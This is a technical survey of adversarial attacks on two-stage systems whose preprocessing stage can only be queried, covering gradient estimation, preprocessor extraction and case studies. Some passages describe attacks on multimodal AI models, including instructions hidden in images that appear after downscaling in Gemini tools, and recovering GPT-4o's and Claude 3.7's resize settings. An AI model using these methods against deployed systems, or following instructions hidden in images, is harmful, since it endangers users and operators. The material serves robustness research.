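# Adversarial attacks on two-stage systems whose first stage can only be queried

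## The two stages and what the attacker can see

An image classifier is a trained function that takes an array of pixel values and returns a label. Small, deliberate changes to those values can make it return the wrong label, and since about 2013 many papers have studied how to find such changes and defend against them. In most of this work, the altered pixels go directly to the classifier. In deployed systems, another component usually crops, shrinks, compresses or cleans the picture first. The attacker's changes must still fool the classifier after that processing. Attackers can often run the component and look at its output, but they cannot change it or compute its derivatives, which the standard attacks need.

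### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under a chosen measure of distance, but that the classifier gives a label other than the true one. The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, and the budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use.

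Two measures of the size of a change are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common L∞ limit of 8/255 means no value changes by more than 8 of those levels.

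Finding δ is an optimisation problem. Let f be the classifier, c the true label and L a loss, meaning a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at predicting c. The attacker wants the δ within budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It repeats one update:

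δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( ∇L(f(x + δ), c) ) )

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then brings δ back within the budget, which for L∞ means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. The attacker also clips the picture itself to keep every pixel in the valid range. An attacker who aims for a particular wrong label uses that label in the loss and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

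Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. People therefore treat a failed PGD attack as a sign of robustness, but this inference depends on PGD having a correct and useful gradient. Defences have often looked strong only because the gradient was incorrect or unhelpful, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

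### The component in front

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write t for the component that transforms the input. The whole system is then f(t(x)), where x is the original picture, t is the first stage and f is the second model. The transformed picture t(x) can differ in size from x. A common crop, for example, keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 picture, so changes the attacker makes to the border have no effect.

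Resizing is very common because most classifiers accept only one input size. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest. Models that take both images and text also resize, but in different ways. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) contrasts two older commercial models, GPT-4o, which uses a fixed size of 512, and Claude 3.7, which uses variable sizing. Compression is just as common, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) singles it out among the routine steps that can badly weaken an adversarial example even though they aren't meant as defences.

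Other first stages change the image more. A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a colour image. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes the hardware versions as proprietary, non-differentiable units whose behaviour is unknown to the user. In face recognition, a detector finds the face, and the system then crops, aligns and resizes it before passing it to the recognition model. Other first stages, called purifiers, are used only for defence. They try to strip adversarial perturbations from the image, for instance by adding random noise and then removing it with a generative model.

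The same structure appears in systems that don't process images. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) concerns a classifier that helps align a device in a particle accelerator. The deployed software normalises and pads each signal before classifying it, and the normalisation depends on the signal's own values. Standard attack tools would perturb the normalised series, but the perturbations that matter are those to the unnormalised signal. Because the researchers knew exactly what the preprocessing was, they could write it as an extra differentiable layer in front of the network, which let ordinary attacks perturb the unnormalised signal.

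### The missing factor in the gradient

To run PGD against the whole system, the attacker needs the gradient of L(f(t(x)), c) with respect to the original input x. The chain rule splits it into two factors. Write y = t(x) for what the second model receives, and v for the gradient of the loss with respect to y, taken at that point. Write J for the Jacobian of the first stage, a table with one row per output value and one column per input value, where each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. Then

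gradient wanted = Jᵀv

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For each input pixel, the product adds up, over all the outputs, how strongly the pixel moves the output times how strongly the output moves the loss.

The attacker can compute v by running the first stage on x, giving the result to the second model and backpropagating through the second model alone. They can lack a useful J for two different reasons. The first stage may be smooth but sit inside a chip or behind an interface, so the attacker has no code to differentiate. Or the derivative may be useless even to someone who has the code. The output of a rounding step, for example, stays flat and then jumps, so J is zero almost everywhere, and so is Jᵀv. Athalye and colleagues call gradients that are missing or wrong for this sort of reason "shattered". The true J would help an attacker facing a smooth black box, but an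 attacker facing a rounding step needs to know how the output responds to changes about as large as the budget.

J can also be huge. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) attacks camera processors and gives 1920 × 1200 as an example size for a raw image. The processor returns three colour values for each raw value, so J would have about 16 trillion entries. PGD needs only the product Jᵀv, which has one entry per raw pixel, or about 2.3 million numbers.

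A system with four pixels is small enough to work by hand. All four pixels equal 0.5. The first stage averages them in pairs, so y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and y₂ = (x₃ + x₄)/2, and the second model receives y = (0.5, 0.5). It computes the score

2y₁ − y₂ − 0.35

which is 0.15 here, and the label flips when the score falls below 0. The attacker therefore wants to push the score down, and the score can stand in for the loss. Its gradient with respect to y is v = (2, −1). Each pixel supplies half of its pair's average, so the rows of J are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and

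Jᵀv = (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5)

The best move under an L∞ budget is to lower the first two pixels and raise the last two, each by ε. The score then drops by ε × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3ε, so any ε above 0.05 makes it negative. At ε = 0.06 the picture becomes (0.44, 0.44, 0.56, 0.56), the second model receives (0.44, 0.56), and the score is −0.03. An attacker who knows only v = (2, −1) cannot work out this move, because v does not show which pixels feed y₁.

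### Why attacking the second model alone falls short

A small perturbation δ changes the second model's input by t(x + δ) − t(x), which is roughly Jδ, and so changes the loss by about v · (Jδ). When x and t(x) have the same size, the attacker can ignore the first stage and run PGD on f as if it received x directly. But this attack doesn't account for J, and it takes the gradient at x rather than at t(x), the second model's actual input.

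In the four-pixel system, the pattern (+0.06, −0.06, +0.06, −0.06) uses the whole budget but has no effect, because each pair still averages to 0.5. Real perturbations can fail in the same way. *Steal the Patch Size* attributes the poor transfer of ordinary attacks to resizing, which distorts their fine-grained patterns.

In *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, Blau, Kawar and colleagues (2022) call a perturbation built on f and tested on f(t(x)) "necessarily sub-optimal". This is slightly overstated, since a first stage that left the perturbation unchanged would not weaken the attack. Phan and colleagues note that camera processing can introduce or amplify adversarial patterns as well as destroy them. In practice, though, the attack can lose a great deal of its effectiveness.

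*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests a standard ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression placed in front of it. With no attack, the system labelled 70.30% of images correctly. PGD on the classifier alone, with a budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy only to 60.76%. When the attacker instead used the real JPEG step in the forward pass and a trained approximation of it for the gradients, accuracy fell to 0.24%. Both attacks had the same budget, so inputs that fool the system existed within it for nearly every image, but the attack on the classifier alone missed most of them.

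Purifiers produce an even wider gap. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) report that a PGD attack reduced a bare classifier to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the better of their two purifiers in front, a PGD attack built on the classifier alone left accuracy at 92.30%. Only part of that accuracy is due to the purifier, since a version with somewhat different settings kept 67.68% against an attack that also took approximate gradients through the purifier.

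How much effectiveness an attack loses also depends on the perturbation. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) tested photographs with perturbations meant to stop face recognition from matching them. In the usual laboratory test, which resizes the whole photograph, a standard attack prevented a match 54.8% of the time. When the same files went through a realistic sequence of detection, alignment and cropping, that rate fell by 30.5 percentage points. A second attack, which distributes its perturbation budget differently, started at 92.9% and lost only 6.9 points.

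### Levels of access

So far, we have assumed that the attacker can submit chosen inputs to the first stage, read its full output, and use a differentiable copy of the second model. Someone who owns the same camera as the target and has the classifier's weights can do all of this. Phan and colleagues work this way with automotive camera processors. Without examining the processor's internals, they can collect as many pairs of raw input and finished image as they like, and each pair gives them millions of output values.

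An attacker who sees only the final label is much worse off. Sitawarin and colleagues study this case, in which the attacker sends a picture to the whole system and gets back only a label. Some attacks work from labels alone by searching along the boundary between two labels. One of them needed an average L2 perturbation of 3.7 against a bare classifier. After the researchers put a resizing or compression step in front, the average rose to 28.5, and neither more queries nor careful tuning fixed the problem. Their explanation is that such attacks compare many nearby pictures, and the first stage maps many of those to the same output, so the attacker wastes queries that give no information.

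Sometimes the attacker knows what the first stage is but cannot run it. A commercial face recognition service, for example, does not release its cropped and aligned faces, but such services tend to find five landmarks on the face, rotate and scale it to a standard template, then crop. Parlayıcı and colleagues built a differentiable version of these steps and optimised their perturbations through it, which raised the success rate by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and on three recognition models that they had not used to make the perturbations. The attacker can then compute a Jacobian, but only for the copy, so the attack's success depends on how closely the copy matches the real first stage.

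The attacker may instead have the second model but know nothing about the first stage. Croft, Du and colleagues (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, 2025) gave the attacker the exact recognition model and varied only the face detector. With the pairing of detectors that was worst for the attacker, the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 22%.

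Papers use these terms inconsistently, especially "gray-box". Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who can run the first stage forwards but cannot differentiate it. *AESOP* (2026), which studies inputs that slow down chains of models, uses it the same way, except that its attacker has no gradients for the later models either. For Blau and colleagues, and for Zhang and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has the classifier but no access to the first stage. Zhang and colleagues point out that this amounts to a transfer attack, in which the attacker crafts an input against the bare classifier and tries it on another system. Räber and colleagues call nearly the same situation "black-box". *Adversarial RAW* (2022), on camera processors, avoids the ambiguity by calling attacks "gradient-available" or "gradient-unavailable".

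| Work | Term | Access to the first stage | Access to the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räber and colleagues | gray-box | can run it forwards | gradients |
| *AESOP* | gray-box | can query it | can query it, no gradients |
| Blau and colleagues | grey-box | none | gradients |
| Zhang and colleagues | gray-box | none | gradients |
| Räber and colleagues | black-box | unaware that it exists | gradients or outputs |
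| Sitawarin and colleagues | black-box | only the system's final label | only the system's final label |

Zhang and colleagues define a gray-box attack differently from Räber and colleagues, and the difference matters when reading results. Accuracy under a gray-box attack is 92.30% with Zhang and colleagues' purifier, by their definition, and 0.24% with JPEG, by Räber and colleagues' definition.

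## Finding out what the first stage does

Many first stages are standard operations from public software libraries, such as a bilinear resize or JPEG compression at some quality setting. An attacker who identifies the operation and its settings can run the same code on their own machine and differentiate it to get J. The attack then becomes ordinary PGD through two known stages, so it makes sense to try identification first. If the operation includes a rounding step, the copy has the same useless derivative as the original. The attacker still needs an approximation there, but can work it out from the code without sending any queries.

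### When the output is visible

An attacker who can read the first stage's output can learn a lot from a few queries. For example, sending the same picture twice shows whether the first stage is random. If the two outputs differ, no single copy can reproduce the first stage, and the attack has to work on average over its random choices.

Feeding the first stage's output back into it shows whether it is idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing (t(t(x)) = t(x)). A resize to 224 × 224 is idempotent because a picture that is already that size passes through unchanged. A crop that keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels is also idempotent, but one that keeps the central 87.5% of its input is not, since it crops again on every pass. Sitawarin and colleagues consider most common preprocessors idempotent, and name neural compression models and a neural denoiser as exceptions. If the first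 stage is idempotent, an attacker can submit an already processed picture and know exactly what the second model will receive. This probe doesn't work on a camera processor, because its output isn't the raw sensor data it takes as input.

Changing one input pixel shows which parts of the output depend on it. If nothing in the output changes, the first stage has probably cropped that pixel away or skipped it. In a nearest-neighbour resize, each output pixel copies one input pixel. In a standard bilinear resize, each output pixel is a weighted average of four input pixels, and in a bicubic resize, it is a weighted average of 16. JPEG works on small blocks, so a change spreads through its block. If the whole output changes, the first stage probably computes something from the entire picture, such as its overall brightness or the position of a face.

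Finally, the attacker can raise one input value a level at a time to see whether the first stage rounds it. If the first stage reduces 256 levels to 16, the output stays the same for about 16 levels and then jumps.

For a resize, the one-pixel probe can recover all of J. Resizing is linear (apart from the final rounding), so J is the same for every picture and each probe reveals one column of it. A 1024 × 1024 picture would need about a million probes, but *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut for attackers who can choose the output size. Common resizing methods treat height and width separately, so two small tables of weights describe the whole operation. The attacker takes a square picture that is black except for a white diagonal, and scales only its height. Each column contains a single white pixel, so each output column shows how much one input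 row contributes to every output row. A second diagonal picture gives the weights for the width. Rounding the outputs to whole numbers makes the recovered weights slightly inexact, but the researchers found that they could ignore the error.

Knowing the name of a scaling algorithm isn't enough to reproduce it, because implementations differ. When Xiao and colleagues worked out the weights that the Pillow library uses to shrink four rows to two with bilinear interpolation, each output row drew on three input rows, where the textbook version uses two. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures so that they became legible only after a system shrank the picture. To do this to Google's Gemini tools and other products, the firm had to identify both the algorithm and the library, because Pillow, PyTorch,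 OpenCV and TensorFlow smooth and align pixels differently. It used test pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges. The resulting blurring, ringing and colour errors were usually enough to identify the implementation.

### When only the label is visible

Sitawarin and colleagues identify the preprocessor from labels alone. They guess an operation, then check the guess with a pair of images that is extremely sensitive to disturbance.

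To build this "unstable pair", the attacker starts with any two pictures that get different labels. They mix the two at random, taking each pixel from one or the other, and query the result. The mixture replaces whichever picture shares its label, which roughly halves the number of pixels that differ. The attacker repeats this until the pictures differ in only one pixel, then halves the gap at that pixel until it is 1/255. This takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are now so close to the boundary between the two labels that a random change to both will probably push them to the same side.

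Next, the attacker guesses a preprocessor and looks for pre-images, which are different pictures that the guessed preprocessor maps to the same outputs as the pair. To find one, the attacker changes a random pixel by 1/255, keeps the change if the guessed preprocessor's output stays the same, and repeats until the picture differs enough from the original. This is easy because rounding removes many small changes. The attacker does all this on their own machine, so it uses no queries.

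The attacker then sends the two pre-images to the real system. If the guess about the first stage is right, the second model receives exactly the same inputs as before, so both labels must stay the same. If the guess is wrong, the second model receives altered inputs, and at least one label will probably change.

For example, the four-pixel system from the previous section has the score 2y₁ − y₂ − 89.25, where y₁ and y₂ are the averages of the two pairs of pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The pictures (109, 109, 128, 128) and (108, 109, 128, 128) score 0.75 and −0.25, so they form an unstable pair. Suppose the attacker guesses that the first stage keeps the first pixel of each pair and drops the second. Under that guess, the picture's second pixel doesn't matter, so they raise it to 140 in both pictures. The real scores become 31.75 and 30.75, and the second picture's label changes,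 which rules out the guess. If they instead guess that the first stage averages each pair, they can raise the first pixel of each picture by 20 and lower the second by 20, which keeps the averages the same. The scores stay at 0.75 and −0.25, and neither label changes.

If the system is deterministic, a changed label proves the guess wrong. Unchanged labels are weaker evidence, because a wrong guess can pass by luck. The attacker therefore takes as the null hypothesis that the guess is wrong, and accepts the guess only if a wrong one would pass every trial with probability at most 0.01. Let p be the probability that one trial exposes a wrong guess by changing a label. The attacker can reach the threshold by running more trials or by moving the pre-images further from the originals, which raises p. If trials are independent, a wrong guess passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so seven trials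 are enough when p = 0.5.

Some wrong guesses pass every time. Suppose the system keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels and the attacker guesses 240 × 240. Pre-images under that guess change only pixels outside the central 240 × 240, which the system also discards. A pass therefore shows that the system discards everything the guessed first stage would discard, but it may discard more. For crops, this lets the attacker find the size faster by binary search, shrinking the guess when the labels hold and enlarging it when a label changes.

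### What extraction costs

Sitawarin and colleagues ran the method on image classifiers from Hugging Face, a public model repository, choosing ten at random for each experiment. Most of these models have a public description of their preprocessing, so the researchers could check their results.

| What the attacker must find | Average queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any resize, from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |
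| Any centre crop | 52 | 1.3 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 | 22.8 |
| A typical resize | 49 | 6.8 |

"Typical" here means that at least two models use the setting. That leaves seven sizes between 224 and 512 pixels, each with bilinear or bicubic interpolation, so the attacker has 14 guesses to check. The search over arbitrary sizes goes through them one by one, and its large spread is probably because the number of queries depends on how far down the list the right answer is.

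Extracting the first stage takes few queries compared with the attack itself. The label-only attacks were allowed 5,000 queries per picture, so extracting even the arbitrary resize adds only about 13% to the queries for one picture, and the attacker needs to do it only once for all pictures. If the system applies several operations, the attacker can extract them in turn, treating the later ones as part of the classifier. Two attacks from the same paper, Bypassing and Biased-Gradient, then use the extracted operation.

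Four years earlier, Xiao and colleagues had identified the resizing settings of commercial services. Each of their probe pictures concealed four animals, each visible only after scaling with one particular combination of size, library and interpolation method. If the service reported a zebra, it was probably using the zebra's settings. They tested 600 combinations (100 sizes, two libraries and three interpolation methods) with 150 pictures. The inferred sizes were 227 × 227 for Microsoft Azure, 256 × 256 for Baidu and 224 × 224 for Aliyun and Tencent. They then used the inferred settings to build 935 pictures that should turn into a sheep when scaled. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or a goat, which suggests that the settings were right or very close.

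### Models that answer in text

Commercial models that answer in text can give different answers to the same picture, so an attacker can't draw a conclusion from one changed answer. *Steal the Patch Size* therefore measures accuracy over many pictures. The models it targets cut the resized image into square patches, each P pixels wide. The attacker sends a grid of coloured cells and asks how many cells are along each side. When the cell edges line up with the patch edges, every patch is a single colour and the model often miscounts. So accuracy drops at regular intervals as the attacker increases the cell size.

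On GPT-4o these drops appeared only after the researchers padded each grid to a fixed canvas of L × L pixels. If the system resizes every canvas to S × S, a cell D pixels wide becomes DS/L pixels wide, so the drops should come at multiples of PL/S. With L = 448 they came every 14 pixels, which gives S/P = 32. That left 448, 480, 512 and 544 as plausible values of S.

To choose between the candidate sizes, the researchers relied on resizing being idempotent. Resizing a picture in advance to the size the system uses should not change the answer, since the system would have done it anyway. They resized pictures to each candidate size before sending them, and counted how often the answer matched the answer to the original picture. The 512 version matched more often than each of the other three, with z-scores from 10.2 to 13.3 against a threshold of about 3.1. No comparison among the other three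 had a z-score above 1.2.

This takes far more queries than Sitawarin and colleagues' method. The full procedure used 48,000 for one configuration, though the drops are already visible with about a sixth as many, which cost $10 to $50. With the recovered settings, the success rate of an attack rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. These figures don't isolate the effect of knowing the settings, because the improved attacks were also designed to fail on the other model.

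### When the right answer is not on the list

All the label-only methods choose from a list of guesses. If the true operation isn't on the list, a wrong guess may pass, and the attacker will then differentiate the wrong operation. It is better for every guess to fail, because the attacker then knows to try another approach.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, tested this with a learned first stage. Many services use a public neural network, called an encoder, to turn a picture into a list of numbers, and train a small classifier on top. For each candidate encoder, the researchers made pictures that look like noise but get almost the same encoding as an ordinary photograph. If the service also gives the noise and the photograph the same label, it probably uses that encoder. The method identified the right encoder in 16 of 18 services and identified none in the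 other two. It took about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of $100, but only about 50 of those queries went to the service. The rest went to the candidate encoder.

When the researchers removed the true encoder from the list, the method named a wrong one in one case out of six. It would probably make this mistake more often with a longer list. The method names a candidate if it is the only one whose score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates. With the five remaining candidates, no score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations above the average, so a wrong candidate could pass only in the narrow range between 1.7 and 1.79. Fu and colleagues put the chance of a wrong candidate crossing the threshold at 4.45%. If 20 wrong candidates each had that chance independently, exactly one would cross it about 37% of the time.

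For some first stages, such as proprietary camera processors, nobody can write a useful list of candidate operations. *Steal the Patch Size* also excludes crops that depend on the picture's content and resizing that varies at random. It recommends reporting such systems as non-identifiable instead of forcing an answer.

### Secrecy as a defence

Keeping standard operations secret offers very little protection, because an attacker needs about 49 queries to identify a typical resize and only has to do so once. Developers often publish the settings anyway. A user called legion1 asked on Google's developer forum (*Preprocessing of hosted `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it`*) how the hosted version of Gemma 4 prepares its images. According to the reply, Google doesn't expose the server's image processor, but the public documentation is the reference for how it works, so an attacker would start there.

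Secrecy is more useful when there are too many possible operations to list. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) transforms every picture using a private key. In the paper's own tests, guessing keys at random produced no useful substitute for the real transformation. Estimated accuracy under Square, an attack that uses only queries, stayed above 83% for each of the substitute models built from the ten most promising keys. But this defence assumes that the attacker cannot compute the transformation. An attacker who can query the first stage doesn't need the key, because every query returns a correctly transformed picture.

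Keys have also failed against attackers with less access. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. The paper's replacement defence can use several secret versions of the layer that turns image patches into numbers, which lets the system randomise its predictions. *Steal the Patch Size* also suggests random preprocessing to protect the settings its attack recovers. The list of possible operations doesn't need to be secret, because an attacker who knows it still can't predict which one the system will apply to the next picture.

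## Estimating the gradient by querying the first stage

When no known operation fits the first stage, the attacker can still measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Combined with the second model's gradient v, these measurements give an estimate of Jᵀv, the gradient PGD uses. The number of queries grows with the number of pixels unless the attacker can exploit some structure in the first stage.

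### From output differences to a gradient

The attacker runs the first stage on x and again on x + hu. Here u is a direction, with one number per input value, and h is the probe size. If the first stage is smooth and h is small, the output changes by about hJu. Projecting this change on v and dividing by h gives

v · (t(x + hu) − t(x)) / h ≈ v · (Ju) = u · (Jᵀv)

The last two expressions are the same sum with the terms reordered, so each extra query measures how fast the loss rises as the input moves along u.

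If u is 1 at one input value and 0 everywhere else, the result is that value's entry in Jᵀv. In the four-pixel system, raising the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises y₁ from 0.5 to 0.55. Since v = (2, −1), the projected change is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and dividing by the step size, 0.1, gives the correct entry, 1. Estimating the full gradient for d input values takes d + 1 queries, including one for x itself.

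A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528. At 30 queries a second, estimating one gradient would take 84 minutes. For a raw camera image of 1920 × 1200 values, it would take about 21 hours. PGD needs a gradient at every step.

The same calculation can train a network that has a black box in the middle. *BOND* (Clark, Rasouli and colleagues, 2025) probes only the black box's inputs and backpropagates through everything else. With 500 inputs, probing one at a time gave the right sign for more than 99.9% of gradient entries. An image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 93.25% accuracy, against 92.94% with exact gradients. A variant that changed all the inputs at once got only 50.5% to 52.1% of the signs right, barely better than guessing, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 82.95%. One-at-a-time probing was practical here because the black box had so few inputs, whereas a first stage that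 takes an image has one input for every pixel value.

The method also needs inputs that can change by small amounts. In *Zeroth-Order SciML*, Tsaknakis, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) used chemistry software that takes molecules as input, and adding a small number to a molecule is meaningless. They had to redefine what the black box included so that its input was a list of continuous numbers.

### Random directions

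The attacker can change all the pixels at once in a random pattern instead of probing them separately. Let u₁ to uₖ be k independent directions whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and let sᵢ be the slope measured along uᵢ. The gradient estimate is the average of the products sᵢuᵢ.

To find its error, write g for the true gradient Jᵀv and assume that the slopes are exact, so that sᵢ = uᵢ · g. Each product (u · g)u equals g on average, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1. Its average squared length follows from an identity in Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*: the average of (u · g)²uuᵀ is |g|²I + 2ggᵀ. Adding up the diagonal entries gives (d + 2)|g|². Subtracting the squared length of the average, |g|², leaves a variance of (d + 1)|g|² for one direction.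 Averaging k independent directions divides this by k, so

relative squared error = (d + 1)/k

The estimate is therefore g plus an error that averages to zero, and its average squared length is |g|²(1 + (d + 1)/k). Its average dot product with g is |g|². Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

cosine ≈ √( k / (k + d + 1) )

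For the 224 × 224 colour picture and k = 1,000, the cosine is about 0.08, and the error is about 12 times as long as the gradient.

Orthogonal directions give a better estimate, because no query repeats what another has measured. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) shows that k random orthogonal directions miss, on average, a fraction (d − k)/d of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about √(k/d).

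| Directions (k), with d = 150,528 | Cosine, independent Gaussian | Cosine, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 150,528 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Single pixel values are also orthogonal directions, so probing 1,000 of them at random is as good as probing 1,000 random patterns, measured by the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. Under an L∞ budget it is much worse, because PGD then uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the attacker knows just 1,000 of the 150,528 signs. If the remaining signs are random, a step increases the loss on average by about 0.7% as much as a step with every sign correct. Random patterns give a little information about every sign, and if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, a step based on these patterns gives about 8% of the full increase, which equals the cosine.

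An attack can succeed with a weak estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) attacked an ImageNet classifier with a single step, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of pictures. To match that 20% on the smaller picture, an attacker would need about 6,300 random directions or 30,000 single-pixel probes. This is only a rough guide, because the classifier in the experiment had no first stage.

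Estimating an accurate gradient takes more queries with random directions than with probing each pixel. A relative squared error of one quarter takes about 4(d + 1) Gaussian directions, and so about four times as many queries as probing every pixel. Berahas and colleagues' 2019 paper concludes that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisation methods that need accurate gradients. Using very few directions per step doesn't avoid the extra queries, because the steps must then be smaller and more numerous. *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. The attacker uses a rough estimate from random directions to find which gradient entries are probably large, then probes those individually more often.

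The attacker can also reduce d by changing a whole tile of pixels together, since Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. With 8 × 8 tiles, the picture has only 2,352 values to estimate, and 1,000 directions give a cosine of 0.55 with the best tiled gradient. The cosine with the true gradient is lower, by an amount that depends on how much detail the tiles lose. Ilyas and colleagues combined tiling with information carried over from earlier steps. Compared with an attack that used random directions alone, this reduced the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries in successful attacks from 1,735 to 1,117.

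A good initial guess can save more queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds gradients from substitute models to the random directions, and weights each by how well it seems to agree with the true gradient. An attacker with the second model could make such a guess by passing v back through a rough approximation of the first stage. If the guess had a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient, it would be as accurate as an estimate from about 15,000 random directions, and one query along it would show whether the loss rises in that direction.

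### Reusing the measurements

Knowing v doesn't change the error formulas above. An attacker who queries the whole system and reads its loss also gets one slope per query, with the same error for the same directions. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes 299 × 299 colour pictures, so one full gradient would require 268,204 loss queries.

With gradient access to the second model, the attacker can reuse each query. The first stage returns a whole image, so the attacker can store the difference t(x + hu) − t(x) and later project it onto any v. The stored differences still work if the attacker changes the target class, the loss, or the classifier behind the first stage. The attacker computes each new v on their own copy of the second model, so the attack needs no classifier queries. For 224 × 224 colour outputs, 1,000 stored differences take about 600 megabytes at four bytes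 per value.

The first stage determines how long the measurements stay useful as PGD changes the image. If the first stage is linear, such as a resize, they stay accurate throughout. Otherwise they gradually become inaccurate. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive small steps, which suggests that an attacker can update part of the estimate at each step instead of starting again.

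### Probing many pixels at once

A visible output also lets an attacker probe several pixels in one query and separate their effects afterwards, provided no two of those pixels influence the same output value. Numerical analysts call this technique sparse-Jacobian colouring. They treat each pixel as a point, join two points if some output value depends on both, and colour the points so that joined points have different colours. All pixels of one colour can share a probe, so the number of probes equals the number of colours.

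Greyscale JPEG processes a picture in separate blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The attacker can therefore raise the top-left pixel of every block at once, and the change in each block shows the effect of that block's pixel. Doing this for every position in the block takes 64 probes, however large the picture is. A 224 × 224 greyscale picture needs 65 queries instead of 50,177, and the result is all of J, not just Jᵀv. An attacker who sees only the loss can't do this, because the loss combines the effects of all the blocks in one number.

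A standard bilinear resize, where each output pixel is computed from a 2 × 2 patch, needs only four probes. The same four probes can cover all three colour channels, because resizing treats the channels separately. But if the first stage adjusts brightness based on the whole picture, every output depends on every pixel, and graph colouring does not reduce the number of probes.

None of the attacks described so far uses colouring in this general form. Xiao and colleagues come closest with their diagonal test picture, which can probe every row at once because scaling only the height never mixes columns.

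Single-pixel probes work poorly on JPEG, which converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds them. Raising one pixel by 8 levels changes each coefficient by at most 2. At quality 50, JPEG rounds the brightness coefficients in steps of 10 or more, so the output often stays the same. Raising all 64 pixels of a block by 2 levels changes a single coefficient by 16, which is much more likely to change the output. The attacker can therefore use the 64 frequency patterns as orthogonal directions, applying each to every block at once.

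### Choosing the probe size

Suppose the first stage in the four-pixel system rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.1. The underlying slope for the first pixel is still 1, but what the attacker measures depends on the probe:

| Probe size h | y₁ before rounding | y₁ after rounding | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.1 / 0.12 = 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 1 |

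The probe of 0.2 gives the exact slope only because 0.6 happens to be one of the rounded values. Any probe between 0.1 and 0.3 gives an output of 0.6, so the measured slope can range from 2 down to 0.67. Larger probes reduce this error because the real change grows while the rounding error stays the same size.

The attack's budget applies only to the final picture, so probes can exceed it. Changing several pixels together can also push an output past a rounding step. With the budget of 0.06 from the earlier example, raising only the first pixel moves y₁ to 0.53, which rounds back to 0.5. Raising both pixels of the pair moves y₁ to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

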